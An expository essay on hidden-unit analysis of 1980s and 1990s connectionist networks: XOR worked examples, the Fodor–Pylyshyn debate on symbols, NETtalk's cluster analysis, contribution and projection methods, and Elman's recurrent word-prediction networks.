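# Hidden-unit analysis of early neural networks and the question of symbols

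## Hidden units, symbols and the question between them

Connectionism is an approach to the study of mind that models abilities such as reading, remembering and recognising with artificial neural networks, collections of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that neuron-like units could carry out logical calculations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the field had attracted much attention by the 1960s, lost much of its research funding after 1969 and revived in the 1980s. The landmark of the revival was *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), in which Rumelhart and McClelland collected the work of a research group that had started in San Diego four years earlier.

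Hidden-unit analysis is a way to study how a trained network does its task by recording the activity of the units between its input and output and looking for patterns. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers applied it to small networks that read English aloud, predicted the next word of a sentence or judged logical arguments. Their findings contributed to a dispute in cognitive science. For about thirty years, most of the field had assumed that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a computer program, but these networks had no symbols built into them.

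### A layered network and its training

The simplest network of this kind has three layers. A modeller sets the input units to numbers that encode the input, and activity then passes along connections to a middle layer and from there to the output units. Each connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. One unit's influence on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences and puts the sum through an activation function, often an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1.

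The units in the middle are the hidden units. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes them as units that help represent neither the input nor the output, so nobody specifies their values, even during training. Some tasks need them, such as outputting 1 when exactly one of two statements is true and 0 otherwise (logicians call this "exclusive or"). Without a hidden layer, an output unit with a simple threshold must stay off when both inputs are 0, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each input alone must switch the unit on, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The two weights together then exceed it as well, so the unit wrongly comes on when both statements are true. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this limitation, among others, in 1969.

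Two hidden units, H1 and H2, remove the problem. Set both weights into H1 to 6 and give it a bias (a fixed amount added to the unit's sum) of −3. Set both weights into H2 to 6 as well, with a bias of −9. Let the weight from H1 to the output be 8 and the weight from H2 be −8, with an output bias of −4. Now make the first statement true and the second false. H1 receives 6 × 1 + 6 × 0 − 3 = 3, which the sigmoid turns into 0.95. H2 receives 6 − 9 = −3, which becomes 0.05. The output unit receives 8 × 0.95 − 8 × 0.05 − 4 = 3.2, which becomes 0.96, close to the desired 1. The four possible inputs give these values:

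| Statement 1 | Statement 2 | H1 | H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The values in the H1 and H2 columns form the activation vector for each input, which lists the activity level of each hidden unit. H1 is active when at least one statement is true and H2 only when both are, so they can naturally be called an "or" unit and an "and" unit. The two middle rows have the same vector, so the hidden layer has dropped which statement was true, since the output does not depend on it.

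Someone who already knew the answer chose the weights in this example. In practice a learning rule finds them, starting from random values. The older delta rule applies to connections into output units. It changes each weight by the product of a small learning rate, the output unit's error (desired minus actual activation) and the sending unit's activation. In the worked case the output falls short by 0.04, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight from H1 by 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 0.004. Hidden units have no desired activation, so there is no error to use in the delta rule.

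Back-propagation of error, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in 1986, carries the output error back along the same weights to work out how much each hidden unit contributed to it. In the example, H1, with its weight of 8, gets a positive share, so the weight into it from the active input goes up slightly; H2, with its weight of −8, gets a negative share, so its weight from that input goes down. (The full rule also multiplies by the slope of the activation function, which makes units near 0 or 1 slow to change.) Training repeats this over many examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives hundreds of thousands of rounds of adjustment as typical. After training, the network may do its task well, but its modeller may not know what any hidden unit is for.

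### Distributed representation

The "or" and "and" units make hidden layers look easier to read than they usually are, because a person can name what each unit does. A network built entirely this way, with one unit for each thing it has to represent, uses a local representation. In a distributed representation, many units code each item, and each unit helps code many items.

In a toy example, a local scheme for eight animals needs eight units, one for each animal. Three units that are either on or off have eight possible patterns, so they can represent the same animals, with (1, 1, 0) for a horse, (1, 1, 1) for a donkey and (1, 0, 0) for a pig. No single unit stands for the horse. The first unit is on for all three of these animals, and only the whole pattern identifies which one it is. Horse and donkey differ in a single unit, so the network will do much the same thing for both. Because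 similar patterns have similar effects, a slightly garbled donkey pattern may still produce the right answer, provided that it stays closer to the donkey's pattern than to any other.

Back-propagation tends to produce distributed codes even when no one designs them in, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A single hidden unit may therefore not represent anything that has a name, even when the layer as a whole is orderly. For this reason, most early analysts treated each activation vector as a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit, and looked at which inputs produced nearby points.

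### Classical symbols and their constituents

The canonical statement of the opposing view is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. It defines a "Classical" model by two claims. The first is that representations are either simple symbols or expressions built out of symbols, and that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. The second is that processes respond to the form of an expression. For example, a rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" works however complicated P and Q are, because it depends only on the expression's form.

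They took both claims literally, as claims about physical structure. The parts of an expression must correspond to physical parts or properties of the system, and these must cause the system's behaviour. Two small machines that both get from "A&B" to "A" illustrate the difference. A classical machine writes "A" whenever "A&B" appears on its tape. A connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" connected to a node labelled "A", and excitation of the first causes excitation of the second. The expression "A&B" on the tape contains a token of "A", but the node labelled "A&B" does not, because only its label has parts. Changing the symbols on the tape changes how the classical machine behaves, whereas relabelling the nodes has no effect on the connectionist machine.

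A classical constituent is literally a part of the whole representation. Whenever the sentence "John loves Mary" is present, the symbol "Mary" is present too, and a process can find it there and operate on it. Being distributed over many units does not give a representation constituents in this sense. Suppose a network represents a cup by a set of fine-grained features, one of which is "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this feature belongs to an analysis of what "cup" means, and is no more a part of the symbol for a cup than the phrase "is an unmarried man" is a part of the phrase "is a bachelor".

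They also considered a proposal to get the effect of constituents from features alone. On this proposal, the thought that John loves Mary is the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. Adding the thought that Bill hates Sally gives {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}, which is also the set for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two, but by their estimate the number of features needed would then approach the number of sentences in the language. The remaining fix is to give the features internal structure, which amounts to reintroducing classical constituents.

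Fodor and Pylyshyn's main reason for thinking that minds must be classical was systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They accepted that networks can process symbols, since a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Such a network would have structured symbols, but in their view it would only implement a symbolic theory in different hardware and add nothing to it as a theory of thought. They compared it to a VAX, a common computer of the time. A VAX can also be described physically as a network of threshold elements passing excitation to one another, but nobody concludes that its programs consist of spreading excitation.

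If connectionists analyzed a network's hidden units and found classical symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn could call the network an implementation of a classical architecture, and if they found none, the same critics could say that it was no model of thinking. Some connectionists were content to be implementers. Others wanted to replace the symbolic account, so they had to explain systematicity "without merely implementing" a classical architecture, as Niklasson and van Gelder put it in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994).

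### The subsymbol

Smolensky had proposed a position between these two camps. He called its basic unit the subsymbol, a term that recurs throughout the literature on hidden units. Istvan Berkeley and Michael Dawson, who analysed several later networks, each used it in his own sense. Smolensky's definition has two parts.

Semantically, subsymbols correspond to parts of the symbols that a traditional theory would use, and they are the activities of individual units. Where a symbolic theory has one symbol for a cup, a subsymbolic theory has many activities that together play the same role, each standing for something finer than a cup. In processing, a subsymbol's value enters into sums and products like those in the worked example above, and no operation finds the subsymbol and copies or rearranges it. A single step in a symbolic program, such as fetching an item from memory, becomes many small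 numerical steps.

Smolensky thought it often important to analyse networks at a higher level, where one could "amalgamate, so to speak, the subsymbols into symbols". At that level, hard rules might describe a network's competence, but its actual behaviour would usually depart from them somewhat because it comes from many soft numerical constraints at once. His theory therefore predicts symbol-like groupings in hidden layers, so finding them does not by itself support the classical view over his.

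Fodor and Pylyshyn were unimpressed by the semantic half of the subsymbolic theory. They saw its representations as the same kind that classical theories use, only finer-grained, because classical theorists had analysed words and speech sounds into fine-grained features for decades. This seems right, and it means that a hidden unit that responds to "has a handle" is compatible with either architecture. The two theories differ over processing, and evidence on that is much harder to get because it requires showing which properties of the hidden activity the rest of the network responds to.

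### Why researchers opened the networks

Smolensky himself listed among the approach's weaknesses that its models are "quite difficult to analyze". The weights hold what a network has learned and act like the program in an ordinary computer, but no one wrote this program, and it is a long list of numbers. A network with 100 input units, each connected to all 100 output units, has 10,000 weights. In 1989 Michael Mozer and Smolensky called what one sees inside a trained network a "big pile of goo".

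For psychologists trying to explain how people read, a network that reads but whose workings nobody understands does not provide an explanation. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, concluded that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. In 1998 Christopher Green asked, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, why anyone should pay attention to such models if they are not theories in the ordinary scientific sense. As his critic Morris Goldsmith summarised it, Green's complaint was that the units and connections are very numerous, that they do not correspond to anything, unlike the variables of older models, and that their interactions are generally unfathomable.

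Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, answered that Green was looking for the theory in the wrong place. He argued that scientists, not models, put forward theories, and that modellers often treat a trained network as an experimental subject whose properties they have to discover. His example was a study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice of networks that simulated deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that causes errors of meaning as well as visual form. Plaut and Shallice varied the architecture, the training procedure and the definition of the task, and the pattern of errors persisted through nearly all these changes. In each network, familiar word meanings had become stable patterns of activity towards which the network settled. The proposed explanation for the errors was this shared property rather than any particular unit or weight.

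Goldsmith's reply is a good answer to Green, but it concedes most of what McCloskey had claimed. Goldsmith and McCloskey both held that a network that performs a task is not yet a theory of the task, and that any theory has to come from people studying the network. The disagreement with Green was over whether such study could succeed, and only actual cases could settle that.

An analysis of hidden units could find classical symbols, meaning items that are present as parts whenever the whole is present and whose arrangement affects how the rest of the network responds. The network would then implement a classical system, which is the role Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed connectionism. Alternatively, the hidden states could explain how the network treats "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" correctly, even though no part of the state for either sentence is a symbol for Mary. This is roughly what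 Smolensky hoped for, and it would make connectionism a rival to the classical theory.

It is also possible that only the analyst uses the structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about labels applies here, since a network makes the same transitions whatever names people give to its units or to clusters of its activation vectors. A grouping can be real in the recorded activity even if the output layer doesn't use it. The most direct check is an intervention, changing or removing an internal activation to see whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. In the small network above, the label "and" for H2 passes this check. When H2 is held at 0, the output for two true statements rises from 0.03 to 0.98 while the other three rows barely change, so the network now computes plain "or".

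## NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud

NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to pronounce English text, had 80 hidden units and over 18,000 weights, so its hidden units were harder to label than those of a network with only two. It was among the earliest uses of back-propagation on a realistic task. Other researchers adopted Sejnowski and Rosenberg's method for examining the hidden layer. Jeffrey Elman, for example, used it to group words in networks that predict the next word of a sentence.

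Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, chose reading aloud because English spelling mixes regularities with exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". Commercial speech systems of the time, such as DECtalk, looked up the pronunciations of common and irregular words in a table and applied phonological rules to the rest. NETtalk uses one set of weights for both. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, asked whether its knowledge still divides into a part that works like a dictionary and a part that works like rules. The network learned exceptions, such as the "v" sound of the "f" in "of". It also got about 90% of the sounds right in words outside its training set, so it had learned regularities too. Rosenberg wanted to know which ones.

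### Seven letters in, one sound out

Text passes through a window seven letters wide, and the network has to give the phoneme (the elementary speech sound) for the letter in the middle. For the "c" in "a cat", the window holds a space, "a", a space, "c", "a", "t" and another space, and the correct phoneme is /k/. The window then moves along one letter. The three letters on either side provide context, since a letter's sound depends on its neighbours. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose seven partly because their computers could train a network of that size in a few days. With eleven letters the network did somewhat better, getting 97.5% of phonemes correct, against 95% with seven.

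They coded the letters locally. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one of the 29 is on. The seven positions together have 203 input units. The phonemes have a distributed code on 26 output units. Twenty-one stand for features of how a speaker makes the sound, such as the place in the mouth or whether the vocal cords vibrate, and five stand for stress and syllable boundaries. The code for /k/ turns on the units for "velar" (made at the back of the mouth) and "stop" (made by briefly blocking the air). The code for /g/ turns on those two and "voiced". The network's output rarely matches a code exactly, so the program picks the phoneme whose code is at the smallest angle to it.

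Before training, each letter needed a target sound. When a word had more letters than sounds, Sejnowski and Rosenberg filled the gaps with a symbol for silence, so that "phone" became /f-on-/. They then trained the network with back-propagation, adjusting the weights after every word.

One training text was a transcript of 1,024 words of informal speech by a child in first grade. After 50 passes the network got 95% of the phonemes right, and it got 78% right on the child's next 439 words, which were not in the training text. The other text was a pocket dictionary of 20,012 words. A network with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the 1,000 most common words and, without further training, 77% on the whole dictionary. After five passes through the dictionary it reached 90%. These figures are for single phonemes, and accuracy on whole words was much lower. The version that Rosenberg analysed got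 90% of the phonemes right in 1,000 new words, but only 49% of the words entirely right.

A network with no hidden units, only direct connections from letters to sounds, scored 82% on the 1,000 common words. Most of the task therefore needs no hidden layer, and the hidden units mainly add sensitivity to combinations of letters.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also argued that the network could not simply have memorised its words. When they changed every weight at random by up to 0.5 in either direction, performance hardly fell, so they estimated that each weight needs only about 4 bits of precision. At that precision the whole 80-unit network holds about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary with its pronunciations takes nearly 2,000,000, so the network must be exploiting redundancy in English spelling. This is compatible with rules, but also with many overlapping tendencies that no one would write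 down as rules.

### How cluster analysis works

Sejnowski and Rosenberg first examined individual hidden units in an 80-unit network trained to 95% accuracy on the common words. About 20% of the units were highly active for any given input, and most of the others were almost inactive. A few units had an obvious function, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity. They therefore went on to analyze whole activation vectors.

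They recorded the 80 hidden activations for each letter of each training word. They sorted these records by letter-to-sound pair, putting every "c" pronounced /k/ in one pile and every "c" pronounced /s/ in another, and averaged each pile. This gave 79 average vectors of 80 numbers each. Hierarchical cluster analysis measures the distance between every two vectors, joins the closest two into a group and repeats until all of them belong to one tree.

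Suppose a network had only two hidden units and four letter-to-sound pairs, with average vectors a = (0.9, 0.1), b = (0.8, 0.2), c = (0.1, 0.7) and d = (0.2, 0.9). The Euclidean distance between a and b is the square root of 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.14. This is the smallest of the six distances, so a and b join first. The next smallest is between c and d, the square root of 0.1² + 0.2², or 0.22, so they join second. The analyst then has to choose how to measure the distance between the two groups. The distances between their members are 1.00 (a to c), 1.06 (a to d), 0.86 (b to c) and 0.92 (b to d). If the analyst uses the average, the groups join at 0.96. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used complete linkage, which takes the distance between the two most distant members. Under that rule, the groups in this example would join at 1.06.

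The large gap between 0.22 and 0.96 indicates that the four vectors fall into two groups. The heights of the joins matter as much as the tree itself, because the procedure produces a tree for any set of vectors, even one with no groups.

### What the clusters contained

In NETtalk, the last join in the clustering, and so the deepest division, was between vowels and consonants. The network had also learned this distinction early in training, when it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, and its speech sounded like babbling. The vowel pairs were grouped mainly by letter, while the grouping of the consonant pairs was mixed but depended more on similarity of sound.

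Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. They found completely different weights after training and no units that did the same job in different networks, but the trees showed the same hierarchy in all three, with some differences of detail. They concluded that the properties that stay the same across such networks lie in groups of units rather than in single units or connections, and suggested that the same might be true of groups of cells in the brain. Three networks are a small sample, but their agreement makes it less likely that the clusters were an accident of one training run.

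The vowel/consonant split may also have come from the output code. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had used output units that represented articulatory features of phonemes, such as tongue height in vowels. Rosenberg removed this possibility by training a version with a local output code, in which each of 55 output units stood for one phoneme or other symbol, so no two phonemes shared a unit. He then averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes over 1,000 new words, leaving out the cases that the network got wrong, though including them made no significant difference. He measured dissimilarity as 1 minus the correlation between two vectors and joined groups by average distance.

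The main split was again between vowels and consonants, with two exceptions on the consonant side. The vowels then divided into front vowels, such as those in "beat", "bit" and "bet", which speakers make with the tongue towards the front of the mouth, and back vowels, such as those in "boot", "book" and "father". Below that, the vowels divided by tongue height. The consonants were grouped mostly by the letters that usually spell them. For example, one group held five sounds that the letter "t" can help to spell, including those in "thin", "this" and "test", and another held /p/ and /f/, since "ph" spells /f/.

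This is nearly the reverse of the first analysis, where vowels were grouped by letter and consonants more by sound. Rosenberg had changed both the output code and the averaging method, so it is unclear from the two studies which change was responsible. The division between vowels and consonants remained after both changes, but the finer structure is less certain.

Rosenberg checked the vowel result with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables whose weighted sums account for most of the variation in a larger set. For ten simple vowels, three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. He interpreted them as lowness, backness and frontness, although the neutral vowel in the second syllable of "women" scored oddly high on frontness. When he used the three factors to predict textbook values for each vowel's place and height, the correlation was 0.96 for both. Three predictors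 fitted to ten vowels would give some agreement by chance, but not this much. Consistent with this result, the network tended to confuse vowels that were close in place and height.

Rosenberg found a simpler source for the articulatory pattern than a model of the mouth built by the network. English tends to spell vowels from the same part of the mouth with the same letters, so place of articulation, and to some extent height, is already present in the direct correspondences between vowels and their spellings. A network that learned those correspondences would pick up the articulatory pattern without having to learn it separately. The clusters are therefore a finding about English spelling as much as about the network, and Rosenberg presented the work partly as a way to study language.

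Elman and the cognitive scientist David Zipser found similar categories in a network that received sounds. For *Learning the hidden structure of speech* (1988), they made 505 recordings of one speaker saying nine syllables ("ba", "bi", "bu" and the same vowels after "d" and "g"). Networks with two to six hidden units learned to label half of the recordings perfectly. On the other half, their error rates were 16% for syllables and 1.5% for vowels alone. Randomly distorting the training sounds reduced these rates to 10% and 0.3%.

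In another test, Elman and Zipser split each syllable into a consonant part and a vowel part and gave the resulting 18 sounds arbitrary codes as labels. One of the six hidden units was on for all nine consonant parts and off for all nine vowel parts. Another was on only for the three versions of "d", which differ considerably in their acoustics depending on the vowel that follows. Because the labels were arbitrary, these groupings had to come from the sounds themselves. As with NETtalk, a new run with different starting weights gave a different pattern of units. The same general kinds of unit recurred, though, and other kinds, such as a unit that was on only for "u", never appeared.

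None of these categories is a classical constituent, because NETtalk deals with one sound at a time and no hidden state stands for a complex expression with parts. But the clusters fit Smolensky's prediction of symbol-like groupings.

### Activations without weights

Cluster analysis uses only the hidden activations and ignores the weights that multiply them on the way to the output units. A hidden unit whose outgoing weights are close to zero has almost no effect on pronunciation, yet it counts as much as any other unit in the distances between activation vectors. Two vectors that are close together can also produce very different outputs. Suppose that two inputs produce activations that differ by 0.05 in each of 80 hidden units, so the vectors are only 0.45 apart. If every difference pushes an output unit in the same direction through weights of size 1, the unit's total input changes by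 4, which is enough to move its activation from 0.12 to 0.88.

In 1989 Dennis Sanger proposed contribution analysis as a remedy. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, define his measure as the product of a sending unit's activation, its weight to an output unit, and the sign of the output that the modeller wants. A positive contribution moves the output towards its target and a negative one moves it away.

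In the "exclusive or" network from the first section, the "or" unit H1 has a weight of 8 to the output, and the "and" unit H2 has a weight of −8. When both statements are true, H1 is at 1.00 and H2 at 0.95, and the target is 0, which counts as −1. H1 contributes 8 × 1.00 × (−1) = −8, which is in the wrong direction, and H2 contributes −8 × 0.95 × (−1) = 7.6, which almost cancels it. The output's bias of −4 then pushes the output toward 0. Both units are strongly on, so their activations alone don't show that they oppose each other, but their contributions do.

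Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk. He computed a contribution for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input. He then ran principal component analysis on the contributions for one output unit or one hidden unit at a time, to find the directions along which they varied most. The results indicated which hidden units were responsible for which parts of the task.

Shultz and Elman needed a version for networks in which some connections bypass the hidden layers. Hidden activations leave out part of what such a network does, because the input also reaches the output directly. Their formula is

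contribution = w × a × 2t

where w is the weight from the sending unit to the output unit, a is the sending unit's activation and t is the target, which is either 0.5 or −0.5, so that 2t is simply 1 or −1. They trained three networks on each of several problems. The networks recruited different numbers of hidden units and the components differed from one to another, but the networks made the same distinctions. In those that compared sums or products with a given number, for example, the components separated "greater than", "less than" and "equal to", and where a network had learned both operations they also separated adding from multiplying.

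Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, later changed the method in two ways. They dropped the sign of the target, because a network has no access to its targets while computing an output. They also stopped rescaling every contribution to the same spread, because this removed the differences in weight size that contribution analysis was meant to include. The change mattered most on the hard problem of telling which of two interlocking spirals a point lies on. Earlier versions of the analysis had never separated the spirals, although the networks themselves did so without error. In the new version, two components separated all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral.

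Three ways of preparing the same kind of data gave three pictures of what the networks had learned. Shultz and colleagues preferred the last, largely because it most clearly showed the distinctions they knew the networks had to make. That is a sensible way to choose a tool, but it is weaker evidence than successfully predicting something unknown. Shultz and Elman suggested testing one such prediction, that removing a hidden unit should damage the function the analysis had linked to it, but they did not carry out the test.

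### Bullinaria's comparison of methods

The most thorough comparison of these tools, Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, used a descendant of NETtalk. The network had a window of 13 letters, 300 hidden units and a local output code with one unit for each phoneme in each of two output positions. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, including many irregular ones, it pronounced all of them correctly, and it got 98.8% right on a set of 166 made-up words. Any method that suggested the network had misplaced a training word was therefore misleading in that respect.

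Clustering the averages for 65 letter-to-sound pairs gave a sensible tree much like NETtalk's. Bullinaria then clustered single words containing the letter "i". The tree put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", although the network pronounced "give" and "pint" correctly. It also put a family of regular exceptions, such as "kind" and "find", among the words with a short "i". The distances between words were rather similar (mean 3.8, standard deviation 0.8), which made Bullinaria doubt that clustering such points made much sense. When he clustered words containing "o", the averages for the different sounds were apparently closer to each other than to the words they were averages of. This matters for NETtalk because its published trees are trees of averages.

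The first two principal components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but the first three together covered only about 24% of the variance, so a plot of them omits most of the variation in the hidden layer. Multidimensional scaling arranges points on a page so that the order of their distances matches the original as closely as possible. For the 65 averages, its rank correlation with the original distances was 0.82, against 0.56 for two principal components. Both methods misplaced some of the exceptions.

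Discriminant analysis uses the known answers to find the direction in the hidden space that best separates two groups chosen by the analyst, here the words with a long "i" and those with a short one. With 160 words in a space of 300 dimensions, the separation was perfect, but it was also perfect when Bullinaria assigned the words to the two groups at random. Even with 14,766 words and made-up words, a procedure that kept adjusting the direction could still separate random groups, though not in a network with only 30 hidden units. A direction that separates two classes may therefore reflect only spare dimensions, and a control with random labels is an easy way to check.

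Bullinaria preferred to use the directions that the network itself uses. Each output unit has a weight from every hidden unit, and these weights form a direction in hidden space. Projecting a word's activation vector onto that direction and subtracting the unit's threshold gives exactly the total input to that output unit. The direction that discriminant analysis had found for long and short "i" was 113° away from the network's own direction. On plots of the output-weight projections, "give" and "pint" were on the correct side, and the words closest to the border were exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind".

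The projections of the hidden layer also explained how the network's behaviour changed when Bullinaria damaged it by shrinking all its weights. All the points drifted in much the same direction, so the first to cross a border were mostly those already near one. The network lost rare exception words first, and its early mistakes tended to give these words a regular pronunciation. A cluster tree of the same words would have given the wrong explanation for these errors, which resemble those of people with surface dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder.

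However, a projection onto the output weights is just the output before it passes through the sigmoid, so it shows how strongly the network favors one sound over another but little about how the hidden units produce that preference. It is also simple only for a network with one hidden layer and one output unit per answer. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's original NETtalk does not have one output unit per answer, because it uses 26 shared feature units.

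### Whether two networks can share a concept

The philosopher Paul Churchland gave clusters a much larger role than the modellers had. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), he used NETtalk and other networks to model how a brain might have concepts. Training divides the space of possible hidden activations into regions, and Churchland proposed that these regions are the network's concepts. On this view, a hidden state's meaning depends on its position in the space, and nearby states have similar meanings.

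Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that this theory gives no way to compare the concepts of two different minds or networks. Two points can be near each other only if they are in the same space, and the axes of a hidden space are the hidden units of one network. Another network has different units and perhaps a different number of them. If two networks each respond to some input with (0.9, 0.1), the match means nothing unless the corresponding units stand for the same things. Establishing that would require an independent account of what the units mean, which the theory was supposed to provide.

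Sejnowski and Rosenberg's results support the premise of this objection, since they could not match units across networks. But their three trees agreed, and a tree depends only on the distances between points within one network, not on which unit is which. In *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell used such distances to measure how similar two networks' hidden activations are. They gave both networks the same inputs, computed the distance between every two activation vectors within each network, and compared the two sets of distances.

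The four vectors from the earlier toy example can serve as the first network. Let a second network have three hidden units and respond to the same inputs with (0.2, 0.1, 0.9), (0.3, 0.2, 0.9), (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.3). The vectors have different lengths, so no one can measure the distance from a point in one network to a point in the other. The distances within each network are easy to set side by side:

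| Inputs compared | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| c and d | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| b and c | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| b and d | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| a and c | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| a and d | 1.06 | 1.22 |

An ordinary correlation between the two columns is above 0.99, so the two networks arrange the four inputs in nearly the same shape. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on one categorisation task and used this kind of comparison to show that the networks' hidden representations were similar, even when the networks used different input codes and different numbers of hidden units.

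This seems a good reply to the claim that the spaces cannot be compared, because it requires no agreement about what any unit stands for. Matching distances are not enough to support Churchland's larger claim, though, because they leave out the outgoing weights. Two networks could match closely and still have output layers that treat "give" differently. Part of the match may also come from the inputs, since similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even before training. Some present-day tests therefore compare trained models with untrained ones.

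## Elman's word-prediction networks

NETtalk's seven-letter window suits spelling, where the letters that affect a sound are usually close by. But an English verb can depend on a noun many words earlier, and no fixed window is wide enough for every sentence. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) describes another problem, which arises when a network has separate input units for each position. The strings 011100000 and 000111000 look like the same pattern shifted by two places, but they have only one active unit in common. A network can be trained to treat these two strings alike, but this will not generalize to new patterns.

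Elman instead presented items one at a time and gave the network a memory. He used this design mainly to study sentences. A classical theory would use symbols to mark words as nouns or verbs, subjects or objects, so a network that handled these distinctions without such symbols would bear directly on the dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### A hidden layer that receives its own past

A simple recurrent network is a three-layer network with one addition, a set of context units equal in number to the hidden units. After each input, every hidden unit sends its activation to its own context unit through a connection with a fixed weight of 1. On the next step, the context units feed into the whole hidden layer through ordinary weights, which training adjusts. In symbols,

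h(t) = f(U·x(t) + V·h(t − 1))

where x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the hidden activation vector, U and V are the weights from the input and context units, and f is the activation function. Because h(t − 1) itself depends on h(t − 2), the hidden layer can in principle carry a trace of every earlier input.

How long a network keeps a trace of earlier input depends on how it is trained. Elman applied back-propagation after each item and treated the context units as extra inputs, so the error was never propagated back more than one step. Chater and Conkey (1992) tested the effect of this limit in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* by training networks to repeat a stream of random bits after a delay. Networks trained in Elman's way managed only short delays, and needed many hidden units even for those. Networks trained by propagating the error back through five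 steps learned the task well with few units. A random bit is useless until the network has to repeat it, so Elman's method does not reward keeping it. Information in sentences is easier to retain, because whether a noun is singular or plural can affect the very next word as well as a later one.

Elman first tried the design on "exclusive or" spread out in time. The input was a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the "exclusive or" of the two before it, and the network had to predict the next bit. After 600 passes, its error dropped at every third bit, because only those bits were predictable. One of the two hidden units was highly active when successive bits were the same, and the other when they alternated, unlike the "or" and "and" units of the worked example in the first section.

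Elman removed the spaces from 200 short sentences and trained a network to predict the next letter. The error was high at the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on, so rises in the error roughly marked where words began.

### Twenty-nine words in order

The main experiment of 1990 used whole words. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, using templates such as "human, verb of destroying, fragile object" or "aggressive animal, eat, human". It joined them into a stream of more than 27,000 words with no breaks between sentences, beginning "woman smash plate cat move man break car boy move girl eat bread". The network had 31 input and 31 output units (two of each were spare), 150 hidden units and 150 context units. Each word had its own input unit, so the input made "woman" no more similar to "girl" than to "smash".

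The network's task was to predict the next word, and it went through the stream six times. Its error, measured against the words that actually came next, fell only to 0.88, while a network with every output unit switched off would have scored 1.0. No network could do very well on this measure. After "woman eat", for example, the next word must be one of the vocabulary's three foods, so the best possible prediction gives "bread", "cookie" and "sandwich" about one third each and is always partly wrong.

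Elman therefore compared the output with the probabilities in the corpus. For each point in a sentence, he collected all the sentences that were identical up to there and counted how often each word came next. Measured against these probabilities, the error was 0.053. The average cosine of the angle between the two vectors was 0.916, where 1 means that the proportions are exactly right. (A network that gave each of the three foods 0.2 would score 1 after "woman eat".)

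To see how the network did this, Elman stopped the learning, ran the stream through once more and saved the 150 hidden activations for every word. He averaged the vectors for each word and applied the same clustering procedure that Sejnowski and Rosenberg had used on NETtalk. The top division of the tree was between nouns and verbs. The verbs divided into those that always take a direct object, those that never do (such as "think" and "sleep") and those that sometimes do. The nouns divided into animates and inanimates, and then further:

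| Branch | Words |
|---|---|
| Humans | woman, girl, man, boy |
| Animals | small ones such as mouse and cat; large ones such as lion and dragon |
| Food | sandwich, cookie, bread |
| Breakable things | plate, glass |
| Other objects | car, book, rock |

Elman supplied the labels. The network had information only about the order of words, not about the size of things or whether they are alive. The psychologist Jay McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

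Elman acknowledged in a footnote that Tony Plate had pointed out a danger in averaging each word's hidden vectors. A hidden vector depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same words. "Lion" and "dragon" would have similar averages even if the network had learned nothing. Elman also clustered all the individual vectors without averaging them. He reported that the tree was the same down to the level of words, and that no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch. This shows that the averaging did not create the groups, but it doesn't show how much of the grouping came from training. The natural way to check that is to cluster the hidden vectors of an untrained network.

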